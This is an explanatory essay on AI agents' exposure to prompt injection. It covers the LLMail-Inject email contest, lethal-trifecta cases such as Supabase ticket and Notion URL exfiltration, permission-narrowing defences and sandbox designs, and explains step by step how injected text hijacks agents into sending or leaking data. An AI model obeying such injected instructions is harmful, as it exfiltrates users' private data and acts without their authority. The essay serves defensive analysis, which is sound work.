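# What Exposes an AI Agent to Prompt Injection: Where It Runs or What It Can Access

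## Prompt injection, and the several meanings of location and exposure

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model. An attacker writes text that reaches the model, and the model follows it as an instruction. The term dates from 2022, when most work assumed that the attacker would be the person typing. Greshake and colleagues (2023) dropped that assumption in *Not what you've signed up for*. They steered applications, including Bing's GPT-4 chat, from a distance by planting instructions in material the applications were likely to retrieve on their own. This variant, indirect prompt injection, matters most for agents.

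An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to carry out a task. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into tool calls (search the mailbox, open a file, send a message), carries them out, adds the results to the model's input and runs the model again. Anthropic's April 2026 engineering post *Scaling Managed Agents* defines the harness in much the same way. An agent's privilege is everything it can read or do through its files, tools and credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that let it act on an account).

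People who deploy agents want to know how exposed they are to prompt injection. They often judge this by where the agent runs, such as on a laptop, on a rented server, or in an isolated environment, or by what the agent can access. Both approaches are hard to assess because "where it runs" can mean four different things and "exposed" can mean three.

### One email, from inbox to tool call

The best step-by-step record of an indirect injection comes from *LLMail-Inject*, a public contest in which Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) invited people to attack a simulated email assistant they had built. Participants could act only by emailing the assistant's user, and they won if the assistant then sent a message the user had not asked for.

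The attacker's email reaches the user's mailbox without a break-in, since anyone can write to an address. Later, the user makes a routine request, such as asking for a summary of the ten latest emails or asking a question about a project. A search component selects the emails that fit the request. If the attacker's email is among them, the harness puts it into the model's input along with the other emails and the user's own words. If the injection works, the model's output includes a call to the email tool with the recipient and content the attacker wanted. The harness cannot distinguish a call the user wanted from one the attacker wanted, so it sends the message with the user's authority.

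One of the successful emails read like a hurried note from a colleague asking for a small favour, and contained nothing that looked like computer code.

In the contest's first phase, participants made about 371,000 submissions. The assistant retrieved the email in 362,000 cases, and in 180,000 of those the email got past the organisers' detectors. Only 7,200 of these undetected emails led to a call of the email tool, and only 3,000, under 1% of all submissions, produced a call with the right address and content. Emails that evaded the detectors were less effective at steering the model than those that were caught. About 19% of the detected emails (34,000 of 183,000) triggered the tool, compared with 4% of the undetected ones.

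The 1% figure understates how often teams succeeded. It is a share of submissions, and teams could retry without penalty, so it counts every failed draft by teams that eventually got in. Teams that beat the text classifier needed 89 submissions on average before their first success, and teams that beat a second language model acting as judge needed 506. At the level where the attacker had to extract a financial figure from another email, 60% of the teams that took on GPT-4o-mini behind the text classifier eventually succeeded, and 17% succeeded against all the defences at once. However, the organisers made it easy for the attacker's email to reach the assistant, which always retrieved it at two of the four levels, and the two models, GPT-4o-mini and Phi-3, are now old. The contest is therefore a poor guide to today's success rates, though it is still a good guide to the stages of an attack.

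Attackers outside contests also target this weakness. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security vendor Barracuda has found phishing emails that target both the human reader and the AI assistant. In 2025, Microsoft issued a public vulnerability notice for an email-based injection against its Copilot assistant.

### Why the model has no boundary to enforce

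Security professionals tend to compare prompt injection to SQL injection, a web attack from the 1990s. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, calls the comparison dangerous because SQL injection has a fix and prompt injection may not.

SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a website pastes a visitor's form input straight into a query, the visitor can type SQL and get the database to run it. A parameterised query prevents this. The programmer writes the command in advance with blanks in it, and the program passes the visitor's input separately to fill them. The database engine treats whatever fills a blank as a value, never as a command.

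A language model has no built-in way to separate instructions from data. Its input is a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and it predicts the next one. Suppose, to take David C's example, that a recruiter's system instructs a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. Although the developer knows which part of the input is the CV, the model receives only the sequence. Developers can mark the CV off with special characters, train the model to give priority to the developer's words, or run a detector over the incoming text. All of these help, but they add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise concludes that delimiters, role labels and written warnings are useful engineering but not a hard security boundary.

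There is also some evidence from inside the models. Chat models receive their input with role tags, which label each stretch of text as coming from the developer, the user or a tool. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) used probes, small classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity which role it assigns to each token. The probes recovered the correct roles both when every tag was removed from a conversation and when the whole conversation was wrapped in user tags. In the second case, writing style outweighed the tags, which marked everything as user text. Probes measure how a model represents text rather than how often it follows injected instructions, but the result makes it hard to regard the tags as a reliable security boundary.

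*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) makes a stronger claim and offers a proof that perfect prevention is impossible. The proof concerns the embedding, the step in which a model converts tokens into lists of numbers. Instructions and data go into the same numerical space, much as programs and data share one memory in an ordinary computer. The paper argues that no guarantee can hold for every input unless some outside mechanism keeps them apart. The proof covers only architectures without an enforced separation, so it doesn't rule out building one that has it. It also rules out only perfect prevention, and a model could still come very close to that or fall far short.

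Prompt injection still succeeds against current models, but less often than it used to. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 held the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, to roughly 0.1% for single attempts on an external benchmark. After 100 attempts by an attacker who adapted along the way, it was around 5–6%. These are Anthropic's figures for its own model, but even taken at face value they show a difference from SQL injection, where repeated attempts don't improve an attacker's chances against a correctly written parameterised query.

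Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that separating data from instructions would be the wrong goal even if it were feasible, because whether an instruction is legitimate depends on the context. Emails often contain instructions, and an assistant that ignored all of them would be useless to a user who wants it to deal with the mail. So an attacker can always try to construct a context in which a forbidden action looks proper, and a defender who tightens the rules will block some proper actions too. This argument seems right for agents whose work is to act on other people's messages. It matters less for the CV scorer, which never has a good reason to follow instructions in a CV.

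Either way the practical upshot is that some injections will succeed.

### Four meanings of "where it runs"

An agent has at least four locations, though people describe it as running "locally" or "in the cloud" as if it had one. The model runs on one set of processors. The harness, which holds the permissions and makes the tool calls, may run on a different machine. Many agents also write and execute code, which needs a machine as well. The data the agent works on (the mailbox, the folders, the customer database) stays where it was stored before the agent was set up.

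Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, shows how widely these can differ. The first two rows below describe its two modes, based on Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*. The third describes an option in Managed Agents, a related service for developers, based on Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes*. A sandbox is a boundary that limits which files and networks a program can reach.

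| Set-up | Model computes | Harness runs | Agent's code executes | Connected data sits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cowork, local session | Anthropic's side | User's device | Virtual machine on the device | Folders on the device; outside services |
| Cowork, cloud session | Anthropic's side | Sandbox on Anthropic's servers | Same sandbox | Folders on the device, through the desktop app; outside services |
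| Managed Agents, self-hosted sandbox | Anthropic's side | Anthropic's side | Customer's machines | Customer's machines; private or public services |

A "local" Cowork session is therefore less local than most people would assume. Cowork has to call Anthropic's interface to work, so the contents of any file the agent reads go to Anthropic's side, where the model is. On the device, shell commands and the agent's own code run inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The harness runs outside the virtual machine, and reads files and fetches web pages from there. In the first version the harness was inside too, but Anthropic moved it out because any failure during the virtual machine's start-up made Cowork unusable. The company judges that the move weakened security only slightly, since the virtual machine still controls which files and networks the agent's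 code can reach.

Where an agent's parts run can also change over time. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, an earlier version of the same help page, describes only the on-device arrangement. Cloud sessions are now the default, and on the Pro and Max plans local sessions remain only for tasks started on the device before October 6, 2026. When a user went from local to cloud sessions, the harness and the code moved to Anthropic's servers, while the model and the user's folders stayed where they were. Knowing that a session runs in the cloud is not enough to tell whether Cowork is more or less exposed to a poisoned email than before, because an agent with a connector to the user's mailbox (an authorised link to the mail service) can retrieve the email in either mode.

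Anthropic markets this separation as a feature of Managed Agents. A customer can keep the agent's code and files on its own machines while Anthropic runs the model and the harness. Anthropic's May 2026 announcement, *New in Claude Managed Agents*, promises that "files and repositories don't leave" the customer's perimeter. But according to the technical documentation, tool inputs and outputs still go to Anthropic, because the model needs the results to work out the next step. So when the agent reads a file, the contents it reads are sent to Anthropic, even though the file itself stays on the customer's machines. The documentation also treats where code runs and how the agent reaches private services as independent choices. An agent whose code runs entirely in Anthropic's cloud can still query a database behind the customer's firewall, through a tunnel the customer has set up.

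### Three factors of exposure

"Exposure" needs the same treatment, and risk analysts have a standard way of doing this. FEMA's *Definition of Risk*, a training page from the US emergency management agency, defines risk as a product: risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. The US Department of Homeland Security's lexicon, which IADC Lexicon's *Vulnerability (degree)* reproduces, gives the usual measure of vulnerability as the likelihood that an attack succeeds if someone attempts it.

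This carries over to agents without much strain. The first factor is arrival: how often an attacker's text reaches the model. A filter that discards an email before it can influence anything works on this factor. The second is compliance, the probability that the model does what the text demands. The third is harm, or what a hijacked agent can then do with the privilege it holds; the worst case has a name of its own, the blast radius. So, roughly,

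risk ≈ arrivals × probability of compliance × harm per hijack.

Anthropic uses two components, how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. The first combines our first two factors, which are worth separating because different people control them. The email contest also shows why the separation is useful, since the attacker's email reached the assistant in nearly every case and almost all the difficulty came afterwards.

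The numbers in this example are invented. An assistant at a small firm receives 50 emails a year that carry an injection and follows the injected instructions in 2% of them, so it is hijacked once a year on average. It holds three credentials. Misuse of the payments account would cost the firm $80,000, misuse of the mailbox $15,000 and misuse of the calendar $5,000. If a hijacker exploits all three, the expected loss is 50 × 0.02 × $100,000 = $100,000 a year.

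Suppose the firm switches to a better model that follows 1% of the injections instead of 2%. This halves the expected loss to $50,000. If the firm instead keeps the old model and removes the payments credential, the expected loss falls further, to 50 × 0.02 × $20,000 = $20,000.

Removing a credential is not always the better choice, though. If the firm had removed the calendar credential, the loss would still be $95,000. Removing a credential beats halving compliance only when that credential accounts for more than half of the total harm. A model that cut compliance from 2% to 0.1% would have brought the loss down to $5,000, a larger reduction than removing the payments credential would have achieved.

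The formula is only rough because its factors influence one another. Removing the assistant's mailbox credential reduces the harm, but it also reduces the arrivals, since the assistant no longer reads email. An agent with a payments account is worth more effort to an attacker than an agent with a calendar, so higher harm may bring more arrivals. Repeated attempts raise the chance that at least one succeeds, as the figures for Opus 4.7 show. The product is still useful as an estimate, but it isn't precise enough to quote to the dollar.

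### Which factor, and which location?

Given these distinctions, the question of whether location or access determines exposure is badly posed. Privilege most obviously affects harm. Location could affect any of the three factors or none, depending on which of the four locations changes.

*Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* (June 2026), from the browser company Brave, describes injections against Tabstack, a web-browsing service that Mozilla hosts in the cloud, and Cotypist, an autocomplete program whose model runs entirely on the user's Mac. Both followed the planted text. Tabstack copied the user's conversation into a form on the attacker's site and submitted it. Cotypist suggested wrong words and risked showing the user's own credentials as suggestions, but these took effect only when the user pressed a key to accept them. Because the two products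 differ in whether they act without approval as well as in where they run, comparing them does not isolate the effect of location. Brave concludes that the risk exists wherever the model runs, but that its form depends on the architecture.

The claim that prompt injection works both in the cloud and on the device is well supported, since one success in each place is enough to show it. Whether injections succeed equally often in the two places remains open, and Brave suspects that local models, which are usually weaker, are easier to fool. The harm differed mainly because Tabstack could act on its own and Cotypist could not. This difference in privilege happened to coincide with the difference in location.

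Moving the code can have a much more direct effect. In an early design of Managed Agents, the code the model wrote ran in the same container as the credentials, so Anthropic's engineers wrote that an injection "only had to convince Claude to read its own environment". They later put the tokens where that code could not reach them. Here the change of location was also a change of access, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two reduced the exposure.

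There are three views of what exposes an agent to prompt injection. The first is that exposure depends mainly on what the agent can access. David C, who regards the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", argues that a successful injection is as bad as handing the attacker the agent's tools, so the agent's privileges should be cut, ideally to those that whoever wrote the incoming text would have. The second is that exposure depends mainly on the execution environment. Anthropic argues that training only shapes what a model tends to do, while sandboxes and limits on network traffic can put a hard boundary on what it can reach. The third is that exposure depends mainly on the path an attack takes. *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, describes an attack as needing both an untrusted source and a dangerous sink, such as a shell or a network connection,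 so the attack fails if the defender breaks the link between them.

People with different views on what exposes an agent to prompt injection agree on a good deal, including that no model will resist every injection. They disagree about whether location or access changes how often an injection succeeds, how much a sandbox leaves unprotected, and when the place an agent runs determines what it can reach.

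## The view that data access and credentials decide

People who hold that access decides exposure usually start from the confused deputy problem, which is older than language models. In the late 1970s, a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, overwrote one of the company's own billing files. Norm Hardy described the incident in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), changing what he called inessential details.

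Tymshare's compiler, which translated programmers' code into a form the machine could run, let customers name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a file in its home directory, so the engineers had given it permission to write to any file there. The billing file was in the same directory. A customer who had learned the billing file's name gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The customer didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

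Hardy found no faulty line of code. The compiler couldn't reject file names in other directories, because customers had good reasons to use them. Checking for the billing file by name would have meant updating the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. The code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the engineers added the permission. Hardy concluded that the compiler drew authority from two sources, the customer and its own permission, and had no way to specify which one it was using. A program is a confused deputy if someone who lacks its privileges can trick it into using them on their behalf.

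Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would give it a capability for the debugging output file. A customer with no right to write to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give.

David C argues that this kind of repair won't work for language models, which is why he calls them "inherently confusable". Hardy's compiler had one fixed line of code for the statistics and another for the customer's output, and lacked only a way to show the operating system which was which. A model that reads an email has no reliable record of whose request it is acting on, so even if it had two labelled capabilities, an attacker could still get it to use the wrong one. The designer should therefore limit the agent's tools in ways that don't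 depend on the model's judgement. David C suggests that if the remaining risk is intolerable, the job may not be a good use for a language model.

This argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on how often the model is fooled. An attacker can't use the agent to misuse a payments account the agent can't reach, however many times they try.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Simon Willison, a software developer who helped coin the term "prompt injection", turned this reasoning into a test. In June 2025 he gave the name "lethal trifecta" to the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The untrusted content carries the attacker's instruction, which can direct the agent to send the private data out through the external channel. Willison (2025) maintains that the only reliable way to prevent this kind of theft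 is to remove one of the three, and that the external channel is generally the easiest to remove. He considers filters that catch most attacks inadequate. In application security, he writes, "99% is a failing grade", because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%.

The channel through which data leaves is not always obvious. In one of Willison's cases, a developer used a connector to the database service Supabase to let a coding agent read customer support tickets. The connector's elevated access bypassed the database's restrictions on who could read what. A malicious ticket could lead the agent to copy private access tokens into the ticket itself, where the attacker could read them. The agent needed only to write to the database, not to send an email or web request. Supabase's documentation recommends a read-only setting, which would prevent the agent from writing to the ticket. In another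 case, Notion's agent had a web search tool that also accepted web addresses, so an attacker could get the agent to put private client data into an address on the attacker's site.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers other harmful actions as well as data theft. It is named after a Chromium browser guideline that forbids code from combining all three of untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Under Meta's rule, until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of three properties within a session: processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision, such as a person who approves its actions.

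Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant, which also serves to compare the two tests:

| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | The mail assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Exposure to untrusted content | [A] Can process untrustworthy inputs | Yes, since anyone can email the user |
| Access | Private data | [B] Sensitive systems or private data | Yes, it reads the inbox |
| Action | Can communicate externally | [C] Can change state or communicate externally | Yes, it sends replies |

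The assistant fails both tests. Meta offers a fix for each property. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, run in a test environment that contains nothing sensitive, or send new mail only when the recipient is trusted or the user has checked the draft. The second fix would cut the assistant off from the user's real mailbox, so in practice the choice is between the other two.

The two tests give different results if the assistant can no longer send anything but can still delete messages. An attacker then has no channel for stealing data, so the lethal trifecta is broken. The assistant still has all three of Meta's properties, because deleting a message changes state, and an injected email could still make it delete the user's mail. Meta's test is better for a designer who worries about sabotage as well as theft.

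Willison argues that one of the pairs the Rule of Two permits, untrusted input and the power to change things, is unsafe even if the agent has no private data. Meta's definition of [B] partly answers this objection, because it covers sensitive systems as well as private data. For example, an agent that reads public comments and publishes posts from a company's official account may hold nothing secret, but the account is surely a sensitive system, so the agent has all three properties and needs supervision. The objection still applies where nobody recognised a system as sensitive, which is roughly what happened with Tymshare's compiler. Meta presents the rule as a way to avoid the worst consequences, and as a supplement to least privilege, the older principle that a program should have only the privileges its task requires. It doesn't claim that the permitted pairs are free of risk.

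### Dropping to the sender's privileges

A stricter rule came out of a discussion on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista, and David C recommends it as "attractively simple". Under this rule, a model's privileges drop to those of whichever party's text it is processing. Nobody would give a stranger access to privileged tools, so a model reading a stranger's email shouldn't have access either.

Suppose a mail assistant can normally search the mailbox, check the calendar, send messages and file them. A stranger who emails the user can do none of these things and can only put text in front of the user. So while the stranger's email is in the model's input, the assistant may only show the user a summary of it. It can't look up the earlier correspondence the email refers to, check whether the user is free on Tuesday, send a reply, or forward an attached invoice to the bookkeeper. If the email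 came from a colleague who can see the user's calendar, the assistant could check the calendar but still couldn't search the mailbox.

Even summarising the ten latest emails becomes awkward. The senders have no right to read one another's messages, so a strict harness would have to summarise each email in a separate run and display the summaries without a model reading them together. If a model did read them together, its input would include text influenced by every sender, and its privileges would have to drop again.

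In the email contest described earlier, this rule would have stopped the attack, because the assistant would have had no tool for sending email while it read the attacker's message. But the rule also removes most of what makes the assistant an agent, since the user would have to read the summary and start a new session to get anything done. The rule also works only if the system knows who wrote the text. A colleague's email may quote a stranger, and an attacker who has stolen the colleague's account would get the colleague's privileges.

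How much the rule limits an agent depends on the agent's job. The recruiter's CV scorer loses nothing because it never needed tools to produce a score. For a general assistant, the rule seems too strict to apply throughout, and most researchers have worked on less strict approaches.

### Tests of narrower permissions

The milder approach is to leave the agent only the privileges that the user's task requires. Researchers have mostly tested it on AgentDojo (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that simulates banking, messaging on Slack, travel booking and general office work. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentDojo as having 97 ordinary tasks and 629 variants in which a tool returns text containing an injection. The usual measures are how many tasks the agent completes with and without an attack, and how often the attacker achieves their goal.

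The simplest defence is a tool filter. Before the agent starts work, a language model reads the user's request and picks the tools the agent will need, and the harness removes the others. In Betser and colleagues' comparison, the filter cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 24.3% to 4.6%. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed also fell, from 71.1% to 62.8%, because some tasks needed a tool that the filter had removed.

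*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) sets finer limits. It checks the tool name and arguments of each call against a list of rules, and blocks any call that no rule allows. A rule might permit Slack messages only to the user. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions by proof, determines whether each change would narrow or expand the agent's permissions. Progent automatically applies changes that narrow permissions but requires approval for those that expand them.

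With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, a second benchmark with ten agent scenarios, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and most of the attacks that still succeeded involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues report that the agent completed tasks about as well with Progent as without it on both benchmarks.

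However, the main tests imitated a careless user by approving every expansion, so the solver's check didn't stop anything. The low rate depended on the policy-writing model, which evidently seldom proposed the permissions the attacker wanted. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no AgentDojo attack succeeded. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so few updates needed review. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because writing rules by hand is error-prone and because a malicious tool result might cause an update to loosen them. The solver in Progent's current version detects such loosening, but someone must still refuse it.

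By default, AgenTRIM classifies read-only tools as low-risk and tools that make lasting changes as high-risk. When the agent proposes only low-risk calls, it has access to all the low-risk tools. When it proposes only high-risk calls, it has access to just those tools, and a second language model judges each call against a short summary of the task so far. When it proposes a mixture, the high-risk calls wait until a later step.

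With GPT-4o, AgenTRIM cut the attack success rate from 24.3% to 2.3% and raised the share of tasks completed under attack from 60.4% to 69.2%. Completion without an attack also rose. The running summary, which keeps the agent on track, probably contributed more to this gain than the restrictions did, since completion dropped significantly when the summary was removed. AgenTRIM takes about 1.85 times as long as an undefended agent and costs about twice as much.

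Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, restrict the data an agent has, not only its tools. In their AgentSandbox design, a persistent agent keeps the user's profile and never deals with outside services. For each task, it creates a sub-agent that lasts only until the task is over and gets only the data that a "data minimiser" selects as necessary. A sub-agent booking a trip to Paris wouldn't have the user's social security number, so a malicious hotel service couldn't extract it. The design also checks messages to and from outside services, so its results don't isolate the effect of limiting data.

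The AgentDojo results are as follows:

| Defence | Agent's model | Attack success, before → after | Tasks completed without an attack, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool filter | GPT-4o | 24.3% → 4.6% | 71.1% → 62.8% |
| AgenTRIM | GPT-4o | 24.3% → 2.3% | 71.1% → 77.1% |
| AgenTRIM | GPT-4o-mini | 35.9% → 2.9% | 67.4% → 66.0% |
| AgenTRIM | Llama 3.3 70B | 49.2% → 4.3% | 70.1% → 72.2% |
| Progent | GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | Little or no loss reported |
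| Progent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% → 0.5% | Little or no loss reported |
| AgentSandbox | GPT-4o | 44.4% → 4.3% | 83.8% → 82.0% |

The AgentSandbox figures are averages across the four settings. In their text, Zhang and colleagues give the undefended attack success rate as 58.84%, but in their table that number is the average share of tasks completed under attack.

The results in this table support the claim that narrowing permissions stops most of the attacks in AgentDojo, across several designs and models. The table is a poor guide to which defence is best, however. GPT-4o has three different attack success rates before any defence, because the teams ran the benchmark differently. Shi and colleagues, for instance, left out two injection tasks that they considered unrealistic. The models are also old by now, and the Claude Sonnet 4 row shows that a more resistant model leaves fewer attacks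 for the defence to stop.

AgentDojo counts an attack as a failure if the harness blocks the call, even if the model was fooled. The figures therefore mainly show that restricted privileges prevent harm after the model has been fooled, as the access view predicts. They don't show that the model has become harder to fool.

Most of the attacks that got past AgenTRIM came from a single injection in the Slack setting, which asked the agent to visit a web page. It succeeded about half the time, because AgenTRIM treats reading a page as low-risk. Across the other 606 cases, only three to five attacks succeeded. Visiting a page does no damage in the simulation, but a request for a page can carry private data out, as Notion's search tool shows. Betser and colleagues acknowledge that tools for reading data can be high-risk and that an organisation may need to relabel them. But when they treated every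 tool as high-risk, the agent completed substantially fewer tasks.

The access view is mainly about harm, and attack success rate is a crude measure of harm. *What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?* notes that a "successful" attack may produce a badly drafted message or delete a code repository, and introduces a benchmark, DamageFlow, that measures the extent of the damage instead. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) describes another system, Ajar, which measures how much privilege a defence leaves open. Such measures would suit the access view better than attack success rate.

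A benchmark also cannot show whether organisations that give their agents broader permissions have more incidents. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) leaves the prevalence of these risks in large-scale deployments to future studies. In such studies, organisations that grant broad permissions could have more incidents even if the permissions made no difference, because they probably also run more agents on more outside text.

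### Why least privilege is hard to write for agents

A phone app does a fixed job, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, and a reviewer can check the list against the code. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that an agent's permissions must depend on what the user asks it to do. Their example is a browser agent that must comment on a particular issue in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. The agent needs permission only to open that issue and write in the comment box.

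If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs different permissions. The harness can clear the agent's input before working out a new policy, but the agent then loses what it has learned. If the harness keeps the input, it has to work out the new policy while that input may contain an attacker's text.

Permissions also need to specify more than a list of tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels at which to apply least privilege. For a mail assistant, these would cover whether it can see the sending tool, whether the current step calls for sending, who the recipient may be, how much of the mailbox a search returns to the model, and how much of this authority a sub-agent inherits. The paper also argues that researchers should count false denials and the burden on users alongside the attacks prevented, because otherwise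 a system that blocked nearly everything would score well.

Agents that operate a whole browser or desktop are even harder to restrict. Progent's rules work because a tool call has a name and arguments that a program can check. An agent that controls a mouse might have a single tool for clicking at a point on the screen, and the same click could open a message or pay an invoice. Shi and colleagues say that Progent doesn't cover such agents. Christodorescu and colleagues consider policies about clicks and keystrokes senseless, and describe a system called ceLLMate that applies rules to the browser's requests to websites instead. That is a sensible place for the rules, though ceLLMate relies on information from each site's developers.

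These difficulties may help explain why developers don't always attempt it. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study with 35 developers of agent products, nine had controls on both the data their agents could access and the tools they could call.

Better policy languages might solve much of this. A more basic difficulty is that useful agents often need all three parts of the lethal trifecta. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article from the security vendor Sophos, Ross McKerchar writes that people want agents to read their data, understand outside material and take action. He adds that pilot projects have failed because the agents were too constrained to be effective. Meta concedes that the Rule of Two is a bad fit for some sought-after uses, such as background processes where asking a person for approval would be disruptive.

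Supporters of the access view can reply that an agent seldom needs all its privileges at once. Meta suggests that an agent could browse the internet without access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate when it gains access to internal systems. AgenTRIM similarly applies restrictions step by step. Separating privileges this way works well for research tasks, where the browsing can come first.

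Restricting access works less well for an assistant that answers customers' emails. To reply to a stranger about an order, the assistant has to read the stranger's email, look up the order and send a message. A careful designer might apply least privilege by letting it reply only to the person who wrote, but that person may be the attacker, who would then receive the data. The designer should still limit the lookup to that customer's own orders to reduce the harm. Hiding the database password from the agent would not have the same effect because, as McKerchar notes, a compromised agent doesn't need a secret to abuse the service it protects.

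## The view that the execution environment decides

Restricting an agent's tools works best when each tool does one thing. A coding agent usually has a shell, which runs any command on the machine, so it can write a program to do what its other tools can't. That program has the permissions of the account it runs under. On a developer's laptop, it can open the developer's files, use the keys saved there and contact any address on the internet, although nobody granted it that access for the task. A program's ambient authority is the privilege it has only because of the account or machine it runs on.

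In *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* (January 2026), NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests agents by attacking them, explains why it isn't enough for the harness to check each command before running it. The harness can inspect a command and its arguments, but it can't control the other programs that the command starts. Attackers exploit this by using a permitted tool to reach a forbidden one. For instance, the command that runs a project's tests looks the same every time, but its effect depends on files the agent may have just edited.

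People who hold the environment view therefore want the boundary beneath the harness, in the operating system, which handles every program's requests to open a file or a network connection. A boundary there applies to whatever the model runs, for whatever reason. Anthropic points out that if credentials never enter the sandbox, nothing inside can leak them, whether the cause is a careless user, an overeager model or an attacker.

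Such a boundary also avoids Willison's objection to filters that catch only most attacks, because an operating system that blocks a connection once will block it again. This holds only for what the boundary covers, and only if the boundary itself has no exploitable bugs.

### How a sandbox handles one command

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a built-in sandbox for shell commands, which is off by default. Suppose a user has turned it on and asks Claude to run a project's tests, which need to download a package.

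The harness starts the command inside the boundary, using a macOS sandboxing feature or, on Linux, a tool called bubblewrap. The same limits apply to every program the command starts.

The file rules let the tests write only to the project's folder and a temporary folder. Even inside the project's folder, the operating system blocks changes to the files from which Claude Code loads its settings, because a command that could edit those files could give itself more permissions. But by default a command can read almost any file on the computer, including files that hold credentials, unless the user blocks them.

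Then the tests try to download the package. The command can reach the network only through a proxy, a program that makes connections on behalf of other programs, which runs on the same machine but outside the sandbox. The proxy checks the name of the requested host against an allowlist, a list of permitted addresses. This kind of rule on outgoing traffic is called an egress control. The allowlist starts empty, so in the manual mode Claude Code asks the user about the first download, and the user can allow the host for the session or permanently. By default the proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so it checks only the host's name, not what the command sends there.

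A command that needs something the sandbox forbids will fail. Claude may then propose rerunning it outside the sandbox, which normally requires the user's approval in manual mode. A user or administrator can disable these reruns.

### Why the file and network limits depend on each other

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced the sandbox, argues that limits on network access and file access are each ineffective without the other. If an agent can contact any server, an attacker can make it send out the user's SSH keys, which give access to other machines. If an agent can write to any file, it can change one that a program outside the sandbox later runs, and regain network access through that program, which has no network limit.

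Each limit gives some protection on its own. File limits alone would stop a hijacked agent from deleting the user's photographs. Claude Code now has a setting that removes the file limits and keeps the network limits, though Anthropic advises using it only for work that the user trusts not to extend its own access. But an attacker can steal data if either limit is missing.

The default settings rely heavily on network restrictions. They let sandboxed commands read most of the disk, including the user's SSH keys, so only the proxy stops the agent from sending those keys out.

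### Three designs for different users

Anthropic's May 2026 account compares three ways of containing an agent. The first contains the model when it writes and runs code in claude.ai, the company's chat product. The other two are the Claude Code sandbox and the virtual machine in local Cowork sessions, which were still the norm when Anthropic wrote the account.

| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Cowork, local session |
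|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Container on Anthropic's servers | Operating-system sandbox on the user's machine | Virtual machine on the user's machine |
| Kernel | gVisor stands between the code and the server's kernel | Same kernel as the user's machine | Its own kernel |
| User's files within reach | None on the user's machine | Writes to the project's folder; reads almost everything by default | Folders the user has selected |
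| Must the user judge commands? | No | Yes | No |
| Overhead | Starting a container | Low | Starting a whole virtual machine |

The kernel is the core of an operating system and enforces its permissions. A container gives a program its own view of files and processes, but an ordinary container shares the kernel of the machine it runs on, so code inside might exploit a kernel flaw to get out. An operating-system sandbox has the same weakness. gVisor intercepts the program's requests to the kernel and handles most of them itself, so an attacker would have to defeat gVisor first. A virtual machine has its own kernel instead of sharing the one on the machine it runs on.

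Anthropic's developer guide, *Securely deploying AI agents*, rates both gVisor and virtual machines as excellent if the developer sets them up correctly. NVIDIA considers gVisor better than a shared kernel but potentially weaker than full virtualisation. Anthropic says programs that constantly open and close files can run up to 10–200 times slower under gVisor, while NVIDIA argues that the overhead of virtualisation is often modest compared with the time the model takes.

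Anthropic matched each product's boundary to its users rather than always choosing the strongest one. A developer can usually tell what a shell command will do, so Claude Code can ask about exceptions. Anthropic doesn't expect the office workers who use Cowork to evaluate shell commands, so it wanted a boundary that doesn't depend on their judgement. The user chooses which folders to share, and Cowork can make a folder read-only, writable, or writable without deletion. A hijacked agent can still damage whatever the user has made writable, and each connector the user adds extends what it can access.

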